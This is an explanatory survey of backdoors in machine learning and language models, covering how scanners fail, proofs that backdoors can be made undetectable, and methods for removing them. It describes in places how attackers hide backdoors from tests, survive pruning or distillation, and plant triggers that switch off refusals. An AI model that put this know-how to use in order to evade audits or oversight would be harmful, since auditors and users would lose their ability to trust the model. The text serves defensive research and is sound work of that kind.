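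Published results often make backdoor defences look better than they are. In *The Last Line of Defense*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on these defences, which include scanners as well as methods that filter training data or repair models. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two easy benchmarks made up of tiny images. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which is much harder. Papers almost never considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the backdoor around it. Many also said too little about how the defence behaves when there is no backdoor for a reader to work out how often it raises a false alarm. The reviewers then ran more than 3,000 experiments with a sample of the defences, which performed substantially worse on harder data and against stealthier attacks. These experiments covered only image classifiers.

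In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built and released the broadest test so far for language models, a collection of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests, label dangerous messages as safe, turn negative in tone, or disparage one particular person. The triggers are single words such as "pls", phrases, a style of writing, or a mention of that person. The auditor has the weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison.

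The researchers tried three search methods that use gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would affect the output. The best known starts with five arbitrary tokens and repeatedly swaps one for another to make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". None of the methods recovered a planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

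A much simpler method did better. The researchers inserted each of about 24,000 randomly chosen tokens into about 150 prompts, then ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Some of the other backdoors had barely worked in the first place.

But the researchers had added the planted trigger to the list themselves, and they inserted every candidate at the position in the prompt where the trigger had been during training. The experiment measures whether an auditor would recognise the trigger on seeing it, which is easier than finding it. A random list of 24,000 tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 would contain a given one-token trigger only about 19% of the time. An auditor could test the whole vocabulary instead, but this would take about five times as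 much computation, and about five times as many other tokens might outrank the trigger. An auditor can't do the same for a phrase such as "the year is 2027", because there are too many possible phrases to test.

Ranking also fails on models that are easy to mislead. In one safety classifier with 4 billion weights, 97% of the random tokens turned "unsafe" into "safe", so the trigger's first place in the ranking meant nothing. In another model from the same family, the trigger for harmful answers ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues found that planted triggers tend to weaken the link between the input and the weights responsible for refusing more than most jailbreak tokens do. Filtering on this measure removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the real triggers. The cut-off is 0.70 in the paper's description of the method but 0.80 in its results, so the filter still needs to be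 tested on new models with the cut-off fixed in advance.

A backdoor trained on various phrases for Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", in some cases 97% of the time. An auditor who tries a few politicians' names could therefore set off a backdoor like this without guessing its intended trigger. Backdoored models could also score up to 10 percentage points higher or lower on a truthfulness test than matching clean models, but the auditor in the researchers' scenario has no such model for comparison.

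### From a clean result to a probability

Some scanners print a number between 0 and 1 that looks like the probability of a backdoor, and it is tempting to read it that way. In one TrojAI round, the contest's scoring rule punished confident mistakes, and a team got the best score with a program that only ever answered 0 or 0.92. Another program from the same team separated clean and poisoned models better but scored worse. A buyer has to work out the probability from three other numbers: how common backdoors are among models of this kind before any scan (p), how often the scanner misses one (m), and how often it flags a clean model (f). After a clean scan,

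chance of a backdoor = p × m / (p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − f))

Suppose that 1 in 100 available models has a backdoor, a figure used only for illustration because nobody knows the real one. Suppose also that a scanner never raises a false alarm and has the same miss rate as Microsoft's scanner, which missed 5 of 41 backdoors with a fixed response. Of 10,000 models, 100 have backdoors, and the scanner misses about 12 of them. All 9,900 clean models pass. A model that passes therefore has about a 12 in 9,912 chance of having a backdoor, or 1 in 800, which is about an eighth of the risk before the scan.

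If backdoors were ten times as common, the risk of a backdoor after the same clean scan would be about 1 in 75. The miss rate is also uncertain because the test included only 41 models. At 95% confidence, it could be as high as 24%, which would make the risk about 1 in 410 at the original backdoor rate.

A positive scan is harder to interpret. Microsoft's test on 13 clean models could not rule out a false-alarm rate as high as about 21%. At that rate the scanner would flag about 2,080 of the 9,900 clean models along with 88 of the backdoored ones, so only about 4% of the flagged models would have a backdoor. In a contest where half the models are poisoned, about 81% of the same scanner's alarms would be correct. Published figures for how often an alarm is correct depend on the share of backdoored models in the test, so they do not carry over to a market where backdoors are rare.

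An auditor can check an alarm by trying the recovered trigger, but a clean scan provides no trigger to try. Repeating the scan also has limited value, because a method can miss the same backdoor every time. One test, which needs only query access, repeatedly feeds a model's output back to it as input, so that the text drifts towards the data used for fine-tuning. In a trial on six backdoored models with 20 starting prompts each, it exposed the backdoor in 19.2% of the 120 attempts. If the attempts were independent, 20 prompts would miss a backdoor only about 1.4% of the time, and about 8% of such trials would miss at least one of the six. Yet the test never exposed the backdoor in one of the models. It is more likely that something about that model defeated the method from every starting point, so more prompts would not have helped. Combining different methods is more promising. In ten of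 the first eleven TrojAI rounds, a combination of the teams' scanners scored better than the best single one.

A clean result from a weak scanner barely lowers the probability that a model is backdoored. If a scanner flags 60% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones, which is roughly the level of the October 2024 language-model round, a clean result lowers that probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 125.

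A clean scan gives no evidence against kinds of backdoor that the scanner cannot detect. The scanner passes models with these backdoors as often as it passes clean ones, so if all backdoors were of these kinds, the risk would stay at 1 in 100. BAIT, for example, cannot detect backdoors that have no fixed response. A real market would have a mixture of detectable and undetectable kinds. Suppose that Microsoft's scanner cannot detect half of all backdoors and misses 5 in 41 of the rest. It would then miss about 56 of the 100 backdoored models, and the risk after a clean scan would be about 1 in 180, instead of 1 in 800. Even if it caught every backdoor of the kinds it can detect, the risk would still be 1 in 200. The share of undetectable backdoors matters more than the miss rate, and contests cannot measure that share, because testers can only plant the kinds of backdoor they have thought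 of.

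## Can a backdoor be hidden from every efficient test?

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that an attacker can hide a backdoor in some kinds of model from every practical scanner, including those nobody has written yet. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on past applications that it kept back. But a dishonest company could hold a secret key that tells it how to change any application slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it. This change is the trigger, and only someone with the key knows how to make it.

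### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two training programs. One is the honest program that the client asked for. The other secretly adds a backdoor and also outputs the key. Both use random numbers, so each can produce many different models. A tester is any program that takes a model and either flags it or passes it. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient tester, the gap between two probabilities is negligible:

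gap = chance of flagging a backdoored model − chance of flagging an honest model

"Efficient" means the tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the scale of the problem. "Negligible" means the gap shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of n as n grows. Goldwasser and colleagues give one version of the definition for testers who can only query the model and a stronger version for testers who read its full description, including the weights.

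A clean scan gives the buyer no evidence about whether a model contains such a backdoor, and training the scanner on labelled examples would not help. An efficient tester could produce its own clean and backdoored models and learn from them, so the definition already covers classifiers like those Huster and colleagues trained for TrojAI.

### Hiding from queries

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient test can detect it using queries alone. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a code that someone with a secret key attaches to a message. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key, even after seeing many others. Secure signatures exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.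 Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of cryptography depends on them.

The backdoored classifier gives the same answers as the original except on inputs that contain a valid signature, so it is as accurate as the original on ordinary data. To find even one input on which the two differ, a tester would have to forge a signature. Trying more inputs therefore doesn't help. Watching the attacker use the backdoor doesn't help either, because one signed input doesn't show how to make another.

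A tester who has the weights might detect the backdoor through weight analysis, by noticing the part of the model that checks signatures, since the proof does not require the attacker to disguise it. But the tester could not find an input that activates the backdoor, so trigger inversion would fail.

### Hiding in the weights

The stronger theorem holds against testers who have both the weights and the training data, but it covers only a simple kind of network called a random-feature network. The first layer of such a network consists of random numbers, and training sets only the final weights, which combine that layer's outputs into an answer. One version, random Fourier features, dates from 2007. For networks of this type, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a backdoor can stay hidden from every efficient tester if certain lattice problems are hard.

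A lattice is a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions. One lattice problem is to decide whether the shortest step between two grid points is below a given length or far above it. Another is to find a full set of short steps that point in independent directions. The proof assumes that at least one of these problems is too hard for any efficient algorithm, even on a quantum computer. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers depends on similar lattice problems, so a reliable detector for the backdoor would also be a breakthrough in attacking that encryption.

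Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar proof for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The proof relies on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the task of telling purely random data from data that vary slightly more in one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. The difficulty of sparse PCA follows from that of the planted clique problem, which is finding a hidden group of points, all linked to one another, in a large random network. The ReLU backdoor can push the classifier's answer only one way.

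In both cases the attacker runs the honest training program on the client's data and tampers only with the random numbers in the first layer. The tampered numbers contain a hidden pattern, but no efficient program can tell them from truly random ones. If an efficient test could tell a backdoored network from a clean one, anyone could check whether a list of numbers was random by running the honest training program on them and testing the resulting network. This would solve the problem that the theorem assumes to be hard, so no such test can exist. Having the training data doesn't help the tester, because the person checking the numbers could use the same data.

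A company could therefore prove that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data and still have planted a backdoor, unless the proof also covered where the random numbers came from. Showing the client the numbers would not expose the backdoor, because they look random. Unlike the signature version, this backdoor can be used by anyone who sees one altered input next to its original, since they can work out the change and the same change works on every other input.

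The theorem also limits what anyone can certify about robustness. A classifier is robust if no tiny change to an input changes its answer. Suppose a training program always produced robust classifiers, and an attacker could make versions of them with a backdoor that stayed hidden even from people with the weights. A tiny change to any input would flip a backdoored classifier's answer, so a certifier that never approves a non-robust classifier would have to reject it. But no efficient tester can tell the backdoored classifiers from the honest ones, so if the certifier were efficient, it would also have to reject practically every honest classifier from that program. The random-features theorem allows almost any method of training the final weights, including methods designed to make a classifier robust.

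### How far the theorems reach

Developers usually train every layer of a network, starting from random weights. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor hidden in the starting weights could be made to survive this training, so their stronger theorem does not cover large language models. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues put the random-features result into practice in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), and their statistical tests detected no difference from clean models.

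The guarantee covers only efficient tests. The hidden pattern is in the weights, so a tester with unlimited time could in principle find it. The guarantee also describes what happens as n grows and doesn't specify how many years a search would take on a particular network. It applies only to backdoors that meet the definition, and Goldwasser and colleagues thought that an attacker who poisons the training data would probably leave detectable traces. It may be possible to remove even an undetectable backdoor without finding it.

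### Catching the trigger in use

A company that runs a model has something that these testers lack, because it sees each input as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when a defender could use this to catch a trigger. They define a game with four steps:

1. The attacker chooses how likely each ordinary input is, and picks an honest function f from a known class, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.
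2. A random draw from the ordinary inputs determines the trigger.
3. The attacker picks a second function from the same class. It must answer differently from f on the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random ordinary input or the second function with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to decide which.

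The random draw in step 2 is essential. If the attacker could choose the trigger, hiding a backdoor would be too easy.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of winning depends on the VC dimension of the class, a standard measure of its flexibility. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign yes-or-no labels in every possible combination. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible chance is

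max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC dimension × ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". If the VC dimension is a million, the defender nearly always wins when the backdoor affects far fewer than one ordinary input in a million.

To win, the defender predicts the honest function's answer on the input in question. It labels a sample of ordinary inputs with the suspect function's answers, then uses a learning method to predict the answer from this sample. The sample is small enough that it probably contains no input on which the backdoor changes the answer. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the suspect function's answer differs from the majority prediction, the defender raises the alarm.

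This strategy takes exponential time, but any class with an efficient learning algorithm also has an efficient defence. For the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which includes scrambled programs, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. This result assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. Even for this class, a defender who had the secret used to build the honest function could easily spot the trigger, so knowing how a model was made could be decisive.

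Defence can also be faster than learning. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a tree with 1,000 leaves sends fewer than one input in a million to leaves 30 or more tests deep. The trigger is a random input, so it almost certainly reaches a shallow leaf in the honest tree. The honest and backdoored trees disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees. The attacker needs such inputs to be rare, so the trigger's leaf in the backdoored tree must be deep. The defender can check for this by running the tree once on an input and measuring the depth of the leaf it reaches.

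The game is easier for the defender than real life because its trigger is drawn at random, while real attackers choose theirs. Christiano and colleagues want to use the game to study AI systems that might learn to behave well in training and badly afterwards. No attacker draws a random trigger in that case, so the researchers are more hopeful about defences that examine how a function reaches its answer, as with decision trees, than about defences that rely on learning.

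### Backdoors that enter through poisoned labels

Many attackers can only add examples to a model's training data and cannot change its weights or random numbers. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that these attackers cannot give a backdoor the protection of a digital signature, where one party can make valid signatures and nobody else can work out how.

The proof concerns a hidden rule that decides which inputs are triggers. The rule may affect training only through the labels, which specify whether the model should give its normal answer or the attacker's. Even the random numbers used in training must not depend on the rule. The backdoor must activate on most triggers and stay inactive on most other inputs.

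Kaneko's lemma is that any training procedure that installs such a rule is also a method for learning it. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the attacker's procedure on them. The resulting model responds to the same kind of triggers, so the defender can test whether an input is a trigger by checking whether this second model activates. If the attacker's procedure yields a backdoor that misses 10% of triggers and activates wrongly on 2% of other inputs, the defender's test is wrong at most 10% of the time. An attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn. A secret key does not change this, because it can affect the weights only through the labels.

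Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, whether a list was a trigger depended on all 16 numbers, combined using secret weights. The attacker fine-tuned a model on labelled lists, and the defender fine-tuned another copy on the same number of labelled lists to recognise the triggers. The results for Gemma 2, which has 9 billion weights, show how often each side was right on new lists, where guessing gives 50%:

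| Trigger examples | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 100 | 62% | 59% | 51% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 79% | 51% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

The other three models followed the same pattern. With 10,000 trigger examples of the hard rule, the attackers' models got 82% to 87% of their own training examples right, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. The rule involves only 16 numbers, so although it is hard to learn with the usual way of training networks, it may not be hard for every algorithm.

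In a second experiment, an input was a trigger only if it contained every string in a set of one to ten. Kaneko tried sample sizes of 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 and recorded the smallest that reduced the error to 5%. The typical sizes for attacker and defender were the same or one step apart in that list. Kaneko also tested three published attacks. The attacker's accuracy was 86% and the defender's 84% for the attack based on sentence structure, 79% and 80% for the one based on writing style, and 90% and 88% for the one based on word statistics.

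The lemma is about reconstructing a rule, so it doesn't help an auditor decide whether a model has a backdoor. It also assumes that the defender has labelled trigger examples, which an auditor with a suspicious model lacks. In ToxScreen, none of the gradient searches recovered a planted trigger. Kaneko partly tested this problem by generating inputs with an existing trigger inversion method and labelling them with the backdoored model's own responses. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels, and with three to eight strings it needed about one step more. With ten strings, most runs did not reach 5% error even with 10,000 examples.

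The defender in the proof also has to repeat the attacker's training. That is practical for a fine-tuned model, but if the poison was in the original corpus, the defender could have to train the whole model again.

The lemma does not contradict the theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues, whose attackers change the model directly or tamper with its random numbers. A buyer who trusts the developer but not the training data therefore faces a weaker attacker than one who distrusts the developer. Kaneko also mentions a 2024 method that writes cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its developers claim that nobody without the key can trigger the backdoor, which does not mean that the weights look clean.

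### Checking every possible trigger

An auditor who specifies the possible triggers in advance can try to prove that none of them works. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, determines how hard this is for ReLU networks. The auditor specifies which parts of the input the trigger may occupy, a finite list of values it may use, the range of inputs to consider, and the attacker's target class. The problem is to decide whether some choice of trigger values makes the network assign every input in the range to that class.

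Wurm proves that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, meaning it is among the hardest questions of the form "is there an x such that every y has a certain property?" Certifying robustness involves only the "every y" part and is one level easier. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no method can answer the backdoor question in general with a polynomial number of calls to a robustness certifier, so the auditor also has to search through the triggers.

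An auditor has many candidates to check even when the trigger is small. A black-and-white patch of 3 × 3 pixels on a 28 × 28 image can have 2⁹ = 512 patterns and 26 × 26 = 676 positions, which makes 346,112 candidates for each target class. Each candidate needs a proof that covers all images in the range. With 256 shades of grey per pixel, the patch can have about 4.7 × 10²¹ patterns at each position.

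Wurm's theorem concerns the worst case, which means many networks may still be easy to check. The undetectability theorems concern typical models produced by a particular dishonest training program, and they depend on cryptographic assumptions. Neither kind of result implies the other.

Wurm also shows that searching by gradual adjustment, as Neural Cleanse does, can find a backdoor that no permitted trigger can activate. In the example, the trigger is a single number that must be 0 or 1. Neither value forces the target class, but 0.5 does, so a gradual search would report a backdoor. Wurm suggests this may be one reason scanners "recover" triggers that nobody planted.

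Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, prove something weaker but more practical. They ask whether any patch of a given size, whatever its pixel values and position, could send at least a chosen share of images to a target class. Their program draws a few images at random and tries to prove that no patch works on all of them. It calculates with ranges of pixel values instead of single values, so one calculation covers every pattern. Because the ranges are slightly too wide, the program sometimes reaches no conclusion.

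In the worked example, the share is 90% and the program draws five images at a time. A patch that works on 90% of images would work on all five about 59% of the time, so the program could clear at most about 41% of the sets. If it clears many more than that, it concludes that no such patch exists, with error rates set at 1%. It needed 95 sets to rule out patches that make the network read any handwritten digit as 0, and 188 sets for the slowest target digit. The guarantee is exhaustive for the patches but statistical for the images, and it covers only images like those in the test set.

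Pham and Sun verified most of the clean digit-reading networks they tried. For some supposedly clean ones, their program instead found patches that worked fairly often. The network in the worked example has three hidden layers of 10 units each, or about 8,200 weights, and the largest Llama 3 model has about 50 million times as many.

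## Can a backdoor be removed without being found?

An owner who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor could still try to clean it. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) defines a language model as successfully cleaned if it answers a prompt containing the trigger as it would have answered the same prompt without the trigger, and if its answers to ordinary prompts stay the same. The paper's method assumes that the defender knows the trigger and can check both conditions. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can check only that answers to ordinary prompts haven't changed.

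### Further training

The simplest method is to keep training the model on clean data in the hope of overwriting the backdoor. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) tried this on backdoored language models, using ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and adversarial training. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports that these methods had little or no effect on the backdoors. A backdoored model makes no unusual errors when the trigger is absent, so there is little for training on clean examples to correct.

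Some backdoors are much easier to overwrite. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments on Llama-2-chat and GPT-3.5-Turbo with backdoors that switch off refusals. Backdoors with short triggers nearly stopped working after one round of renewed safety training, while those with long triggers kept a high attack success rate through several rounds. With a short trigger, the harmful request itself still dominates the activity in the model's middle layers, so safety training on similar requests without the trigger changes the pathway the backdoor uses. According to the survey, long triggers may not look natural in real use.

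In a newer approach, the defender plants another backdoor and then removes it. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes fine-tuning the model to misbehave on a trigger the defender chooses, then fine-tuning it again to behave well on that trigger. If the two backdoors share internal mechanisms, removing the known one should also weaken the unknown one.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this idea in 115 experiments on models that operate software tools. Planting the defender's backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and training it away erased almost all the rest. The original backdoor never survived both steps when its trigger was of the same general type as the defender's. When the researchers installed up to four backdoors together, planting the defender's erased only about 36%, but unlearning one known backdoor then erased 52 of the 60 others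 in the same models.

These results are far better than those in *Sleeper Agents*, but the owner of a downloaded model does not know what type of trigger to imitate and cannot tell whether the procedure worked.

### Pruning and distillation

*Fine-Pruning* (2018) removes units from the network, building on the observation that triggered inputs activate units that stay dormant on clean inputs. The defender runs clean inputs through the model and deletes the least active units first. This cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% in a face recogniser, from 77% to 13% in a speech recogniser, and from 98% to 35% in a traffic-sign recogniser. The paper describes how an attacker who expects pruning can adapt by concentrating the backdoor in units that the model needs for clean inputs.

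Reese and colleagues describe SEAM, a method developed in the TrojAI programme. It first trains the model on clean data with random labels, which destroys both its ordinary skill and the backdoor. It then restores the skill with a small set of correctly labelled examples. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger but does need some trustworthy data.

Distillation trains a new network, the student, to imitate the suspect model, the teacher. If the student sees only the teacher's answers to clean inputs, it may never learn the backdoor, but a student that imitates the teacher too closely can copy the backdoor as well. Some methods have no clean data, so they generate inputs on which the two networks disagree. *DHBE* (2023) points out that a student trained this way comes to match the teacher on all inputs, including triggered ones, unless something prevents this. In *Robust Knowledge Distillation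 Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* (2024), students similar in design to their teacher acquired most of the backdoor under ordinary distillation, and the paper's own defence still left more than 10% of it. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports that existing backdoors in language models do not reliably pass to a student, but that an attacker who anticipates the distillation data can build one that does.

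### Adding noise to inputs

Randomised smoothing runs a classifier on many copies of an input, each with different random noise, and takes a majority vote. If the trigger is small compared with the noise, the noisy copies look much the same with or without it, so the vote barely changes. *RAB* (2020) turns this into a guarantee by adding noise to the training data as well. Given a limit on the size of the trigger pattern, it proves the conditions under which a smoothed classifier trained on poisoned data must give the same answer as one trained without the triggers.

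The guarantee covers only triggers below the limit, and an attacker has no reason to stay below it. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found the approach feasible in theory but limited in effect. A buyer who has only the finished weights also can't add noise to the training data. Adding noise only to the inputs fails against a dishonest developer, as Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. The developer can make the model wrong on every input close to the chosen one, so all the noisy copies get the same wrong answer. These inputs are such a tiny share of the total that the model's measured accuracy hardly drops.

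### TrojAI's mitigation rounds

In its second phase, TrojAI also tested programs that clean models. NIST gave each program a set of models without saying which were poisoned, sometimes with a few data samples, and then tested the returned models on clean and triggered inputs. The main score was called fidelity:

fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before × accuracy after / accuracy before

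If cleaning cuts attack success from 90% to 18% and accuracy from 80% to 76%, it removes 80% of the attack success and keeps 95% of the accuracy, so fidelity is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. For language models, accuracy is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. If the model had no backdoor to begin with, the first factor is set to 1.

The best of seven entries in the language-model round of late 2024 scored 0.52, and the triggers in its cleaned models still worked 66% of the time. Even that score overstates the result, because the leaderboard averages imply that about three in seven of the models were clean, so a program that returned every model unchanged would have scored about 0.43. The entry that reduced attack success the most, to about 41%, had a fidelity of 0.30 and left its models scoring 25% on MMLU, the same as guessing on four-option questions.

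Results were better for image classifiers, but the improvement came from screening inputs rather than repairing the models. On one set, a simple form of weight pruning reached a fidelity of 0.52, while screening inputs as they arrive reached 0.97. The screening method records the model's internal activity on 300 clean images and compares each new input's activity with it. A separate network, trained on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them with backdoors, then corrects activity that looks wrong. This cut attack success to 7%. In a related test, replacing the reference images with images from an unrelated domain raised attack success from 18% to 29%. The backdoor also stays in the weights, so anyone who copies the model without the screening program gets a working backdoor.

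Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved. Cleaning can reduce the threat, but the defender cannot be certain that nothing remains.

### Cleaning with a guarantee

The previous section described backdoors that no efficient test can detect. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a defender can sometimes remove even these. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

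The idea comes from a method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers and keeps the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 20 + 30, we pick a random number, say 57, and use the program to compute 20 + 57 = 77 and 30 − 57 = −27, which wraps around at 100 to 73. We then use it to add 77 and 73, which gives 150, or 50 after wrapping around. The chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong is at most 45%, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. This works even if the program is wrong on 20 + 30 itself, because the procedure almost never uses that input.

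This version works because the errors are random. An attacker could instead corrupt every pair of numbers that adds up to 50, which is only 1% of all pairs, and the last step would always fail, so a defence against a deliberate backdoor needs more carefully chosen questions.

Goldwasser and colleagues show how to do this when the correct answer is close to a linear function of the inputs, meaning that it changes at a constant rate along any straight line. A customer submits an input x, which an attacker may have chosen. The defender then does the following:

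1. Pick a random point from the range of ordinary inputs.
2. Draw a line from x through that point to the edge of the range, and pick another point on the line. The rule for picking it ensures that this point, taken by itself, is also a random ordinary input.
3. Ask the suspect model for its answers at the two points, and extend the straight line through them back to x.
4. Repeat with new points and take the median of the results.

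Suppose the two points lie 80% and 90% of the way from x to the edge, and the model outputs 26 and 28. The output rises by 2 for each tenth of the distance, so at x it should be 26 − 16 = 10. A backdoored model might output 500 at x, but the defender does not use that output. The model may also be wrong at some of the random points, but not at many, because it would then have failed an ordinary accuracy test. The median estimate therefore stays near 10.

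Whatever the attacker did to the model, the final answer is guaranteed, except with negligible probability, to be close to the one a clean linear function would give. The number of queries does not depend on how many numbers make up the input, whereas training a new linear model takes more examples as the input grows.

The proof requires the suspect model to be accurate on ordinary inputs, which the defender can check with a modest random sample. It also requires a task in which the correct answers are nearly linear and ordinary inputs are spread evenly over a known convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points). The defender generally has to assume that the task has this structure. The attacker may control the model and the input x, but not the task. In Christiano and colleagues' game, the attacker instead chose the ordinary inputs, and the trigger was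 chosen at random.

The method also magnifies small errors. In a ball with 1,000 dimensions, half of all random points lie more than 99.9% of the way from the centre to the surface. The two points on a line are therefore usually close together and far from x, and a slight error in either answer becomes a large one at x. For an input of n numbers, the basic theorem requires the suspect model to be 20n times as accurate on most inputs as the cleaned answer will be, or 20,000 times for 1,000 numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues extend the method to polynomials by using more points on each line. For quadratic functions of 1,000 numbers, their proven bound requires the suspect model to be about 400 billion times as accurate as the cleaned answer.

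Another of their methods builds a new model, for a class of yes-or-no tasks that includes shallow decision trees. The defender queries the suspect model to find which combinations of inputs matter, then estimates the weight of each combination from fresh data. Only the list of combinations comes from the suspect model, and the attacker cannot change that list without making the model noticeably less accurate.

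No method of this kind can work for every task. If the correct answers follow no pattern, querying the suspect model is no more useful than collecting new labelled examples, so cleaning it takes as much work as training again. Large language models are very different from the cases with proofs, because prompts are not spread evenly over a convex region and nobody has shown that good answers to them follow a simple function. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary and do not settle whether more realistic tasks have a suitable structure, or whether reading the weights would help.

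### Removing poison that someone has found

Removal should be easier when the owner knows exactly which training examples were poisoned. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods that avoid full retraining. They gave each method the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training or fine-tuning. The models were an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images and a GPT-2 model with 355 million weights, fine-tuned to classify film reviews.

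The researchers used four kinds of poisoning. Targeted poisoning makes the image classifier mislabel particular pictures, and a backdoor makes GPT-2 misjudge reviews that contain a trigger word such as "Disney". Indiscriminate poisoning lowers the classifier's overall accuracy. Gaussian poisoning adds random noise to some training examples, which does no harm but leaves a measurable trace in the model.

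No method matched retraining across these tests. The table shows the image classifier's accuracy after indiscriminate poisoning for four of the methods. Retraining without the poison gave 89.2%.

| | 750 poisoned images | 1,000 | 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 81.7% | 77.2% | 69.6% |
| More training on the clean images | 87.7% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains the model to depart from its old answers on the poison only | 85.5% | 85.5% | 84.2% |
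| More training of the last layers only | 71.2% | 72.7% | 63.8% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 49.9% | 50.7% | 43.3% |

Training further on the clean images nearly repaired this damage but typically failed against targeted and Gaussian poisoning, even though the model's general accuracy stayed high. Gradient ascent, which reverses the training updates for the poisoned examples, helped against targeted and Gaussian poisoning in the image classifier but not in GPT-2. After indiscriminate poisoning, it reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance.

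*MUBox* (2025), another benchmark, also found that results vary greatly with the type and amount of poisoning. One method that handled 2,500 mislabelled images could not preserve the model's accuracy when it had to unlearn 5,000.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on linear models. Poisoned examples move a model further than the same number of ordinary examples, so undoing their effect takes more steps than a small computing budget allows. They also move it in directions that clean data don't affect. In a linear model, for example, each training example changes a weight in proportion to the input that the weight multiplies. If a trigger uses a pixel that is always zero in clean pictures, training on clean pictures never changes that pixel's weight. An unlearning method therefore has to use the poisoned examples themselves.

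The study's results also depended on the test used to check the unlearning. A common one is membership inference, which uses a model's loss on an example to infer whether the example was in the training data. Most of the eight methods did well on this test, but the Gaussian poison showed that they had not removed the data. The researchers had recorded the noise added to each of 750 images, and they measured how closely it aligned with the changes to that image that would most affect the model's loss. In a model that has never seen the noise, these scores average zero. In the poisoned classifier the average was 0.346 away from zero, and after unlearning with noisy gradient descent (more training on clean data, with random noise in the updates) it was still 0.234 away. With 750 images, chance would typically move the average by about 0.04.

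A model can therefore pass an unlearning test and still carry the influence of the deleted data. The membership test measures whether the model responds to the deleted examples as if it had been trained on them, while a backdoor affects its answers to new inputs. An owner who wants to remove a behaviour has to test for that behaviour, and testing for a backdoor requires the trigger.

Even retraining, the standard for all these comparisons, removes a backdoor only if the owner has found all the poisoned examples. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) considers the more realistic case in which the owner has identified only some of them. Retraining without the identified examples then fails because the remaining ones implant the backdoor again.

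## Can a model be shown to hold no personal data?

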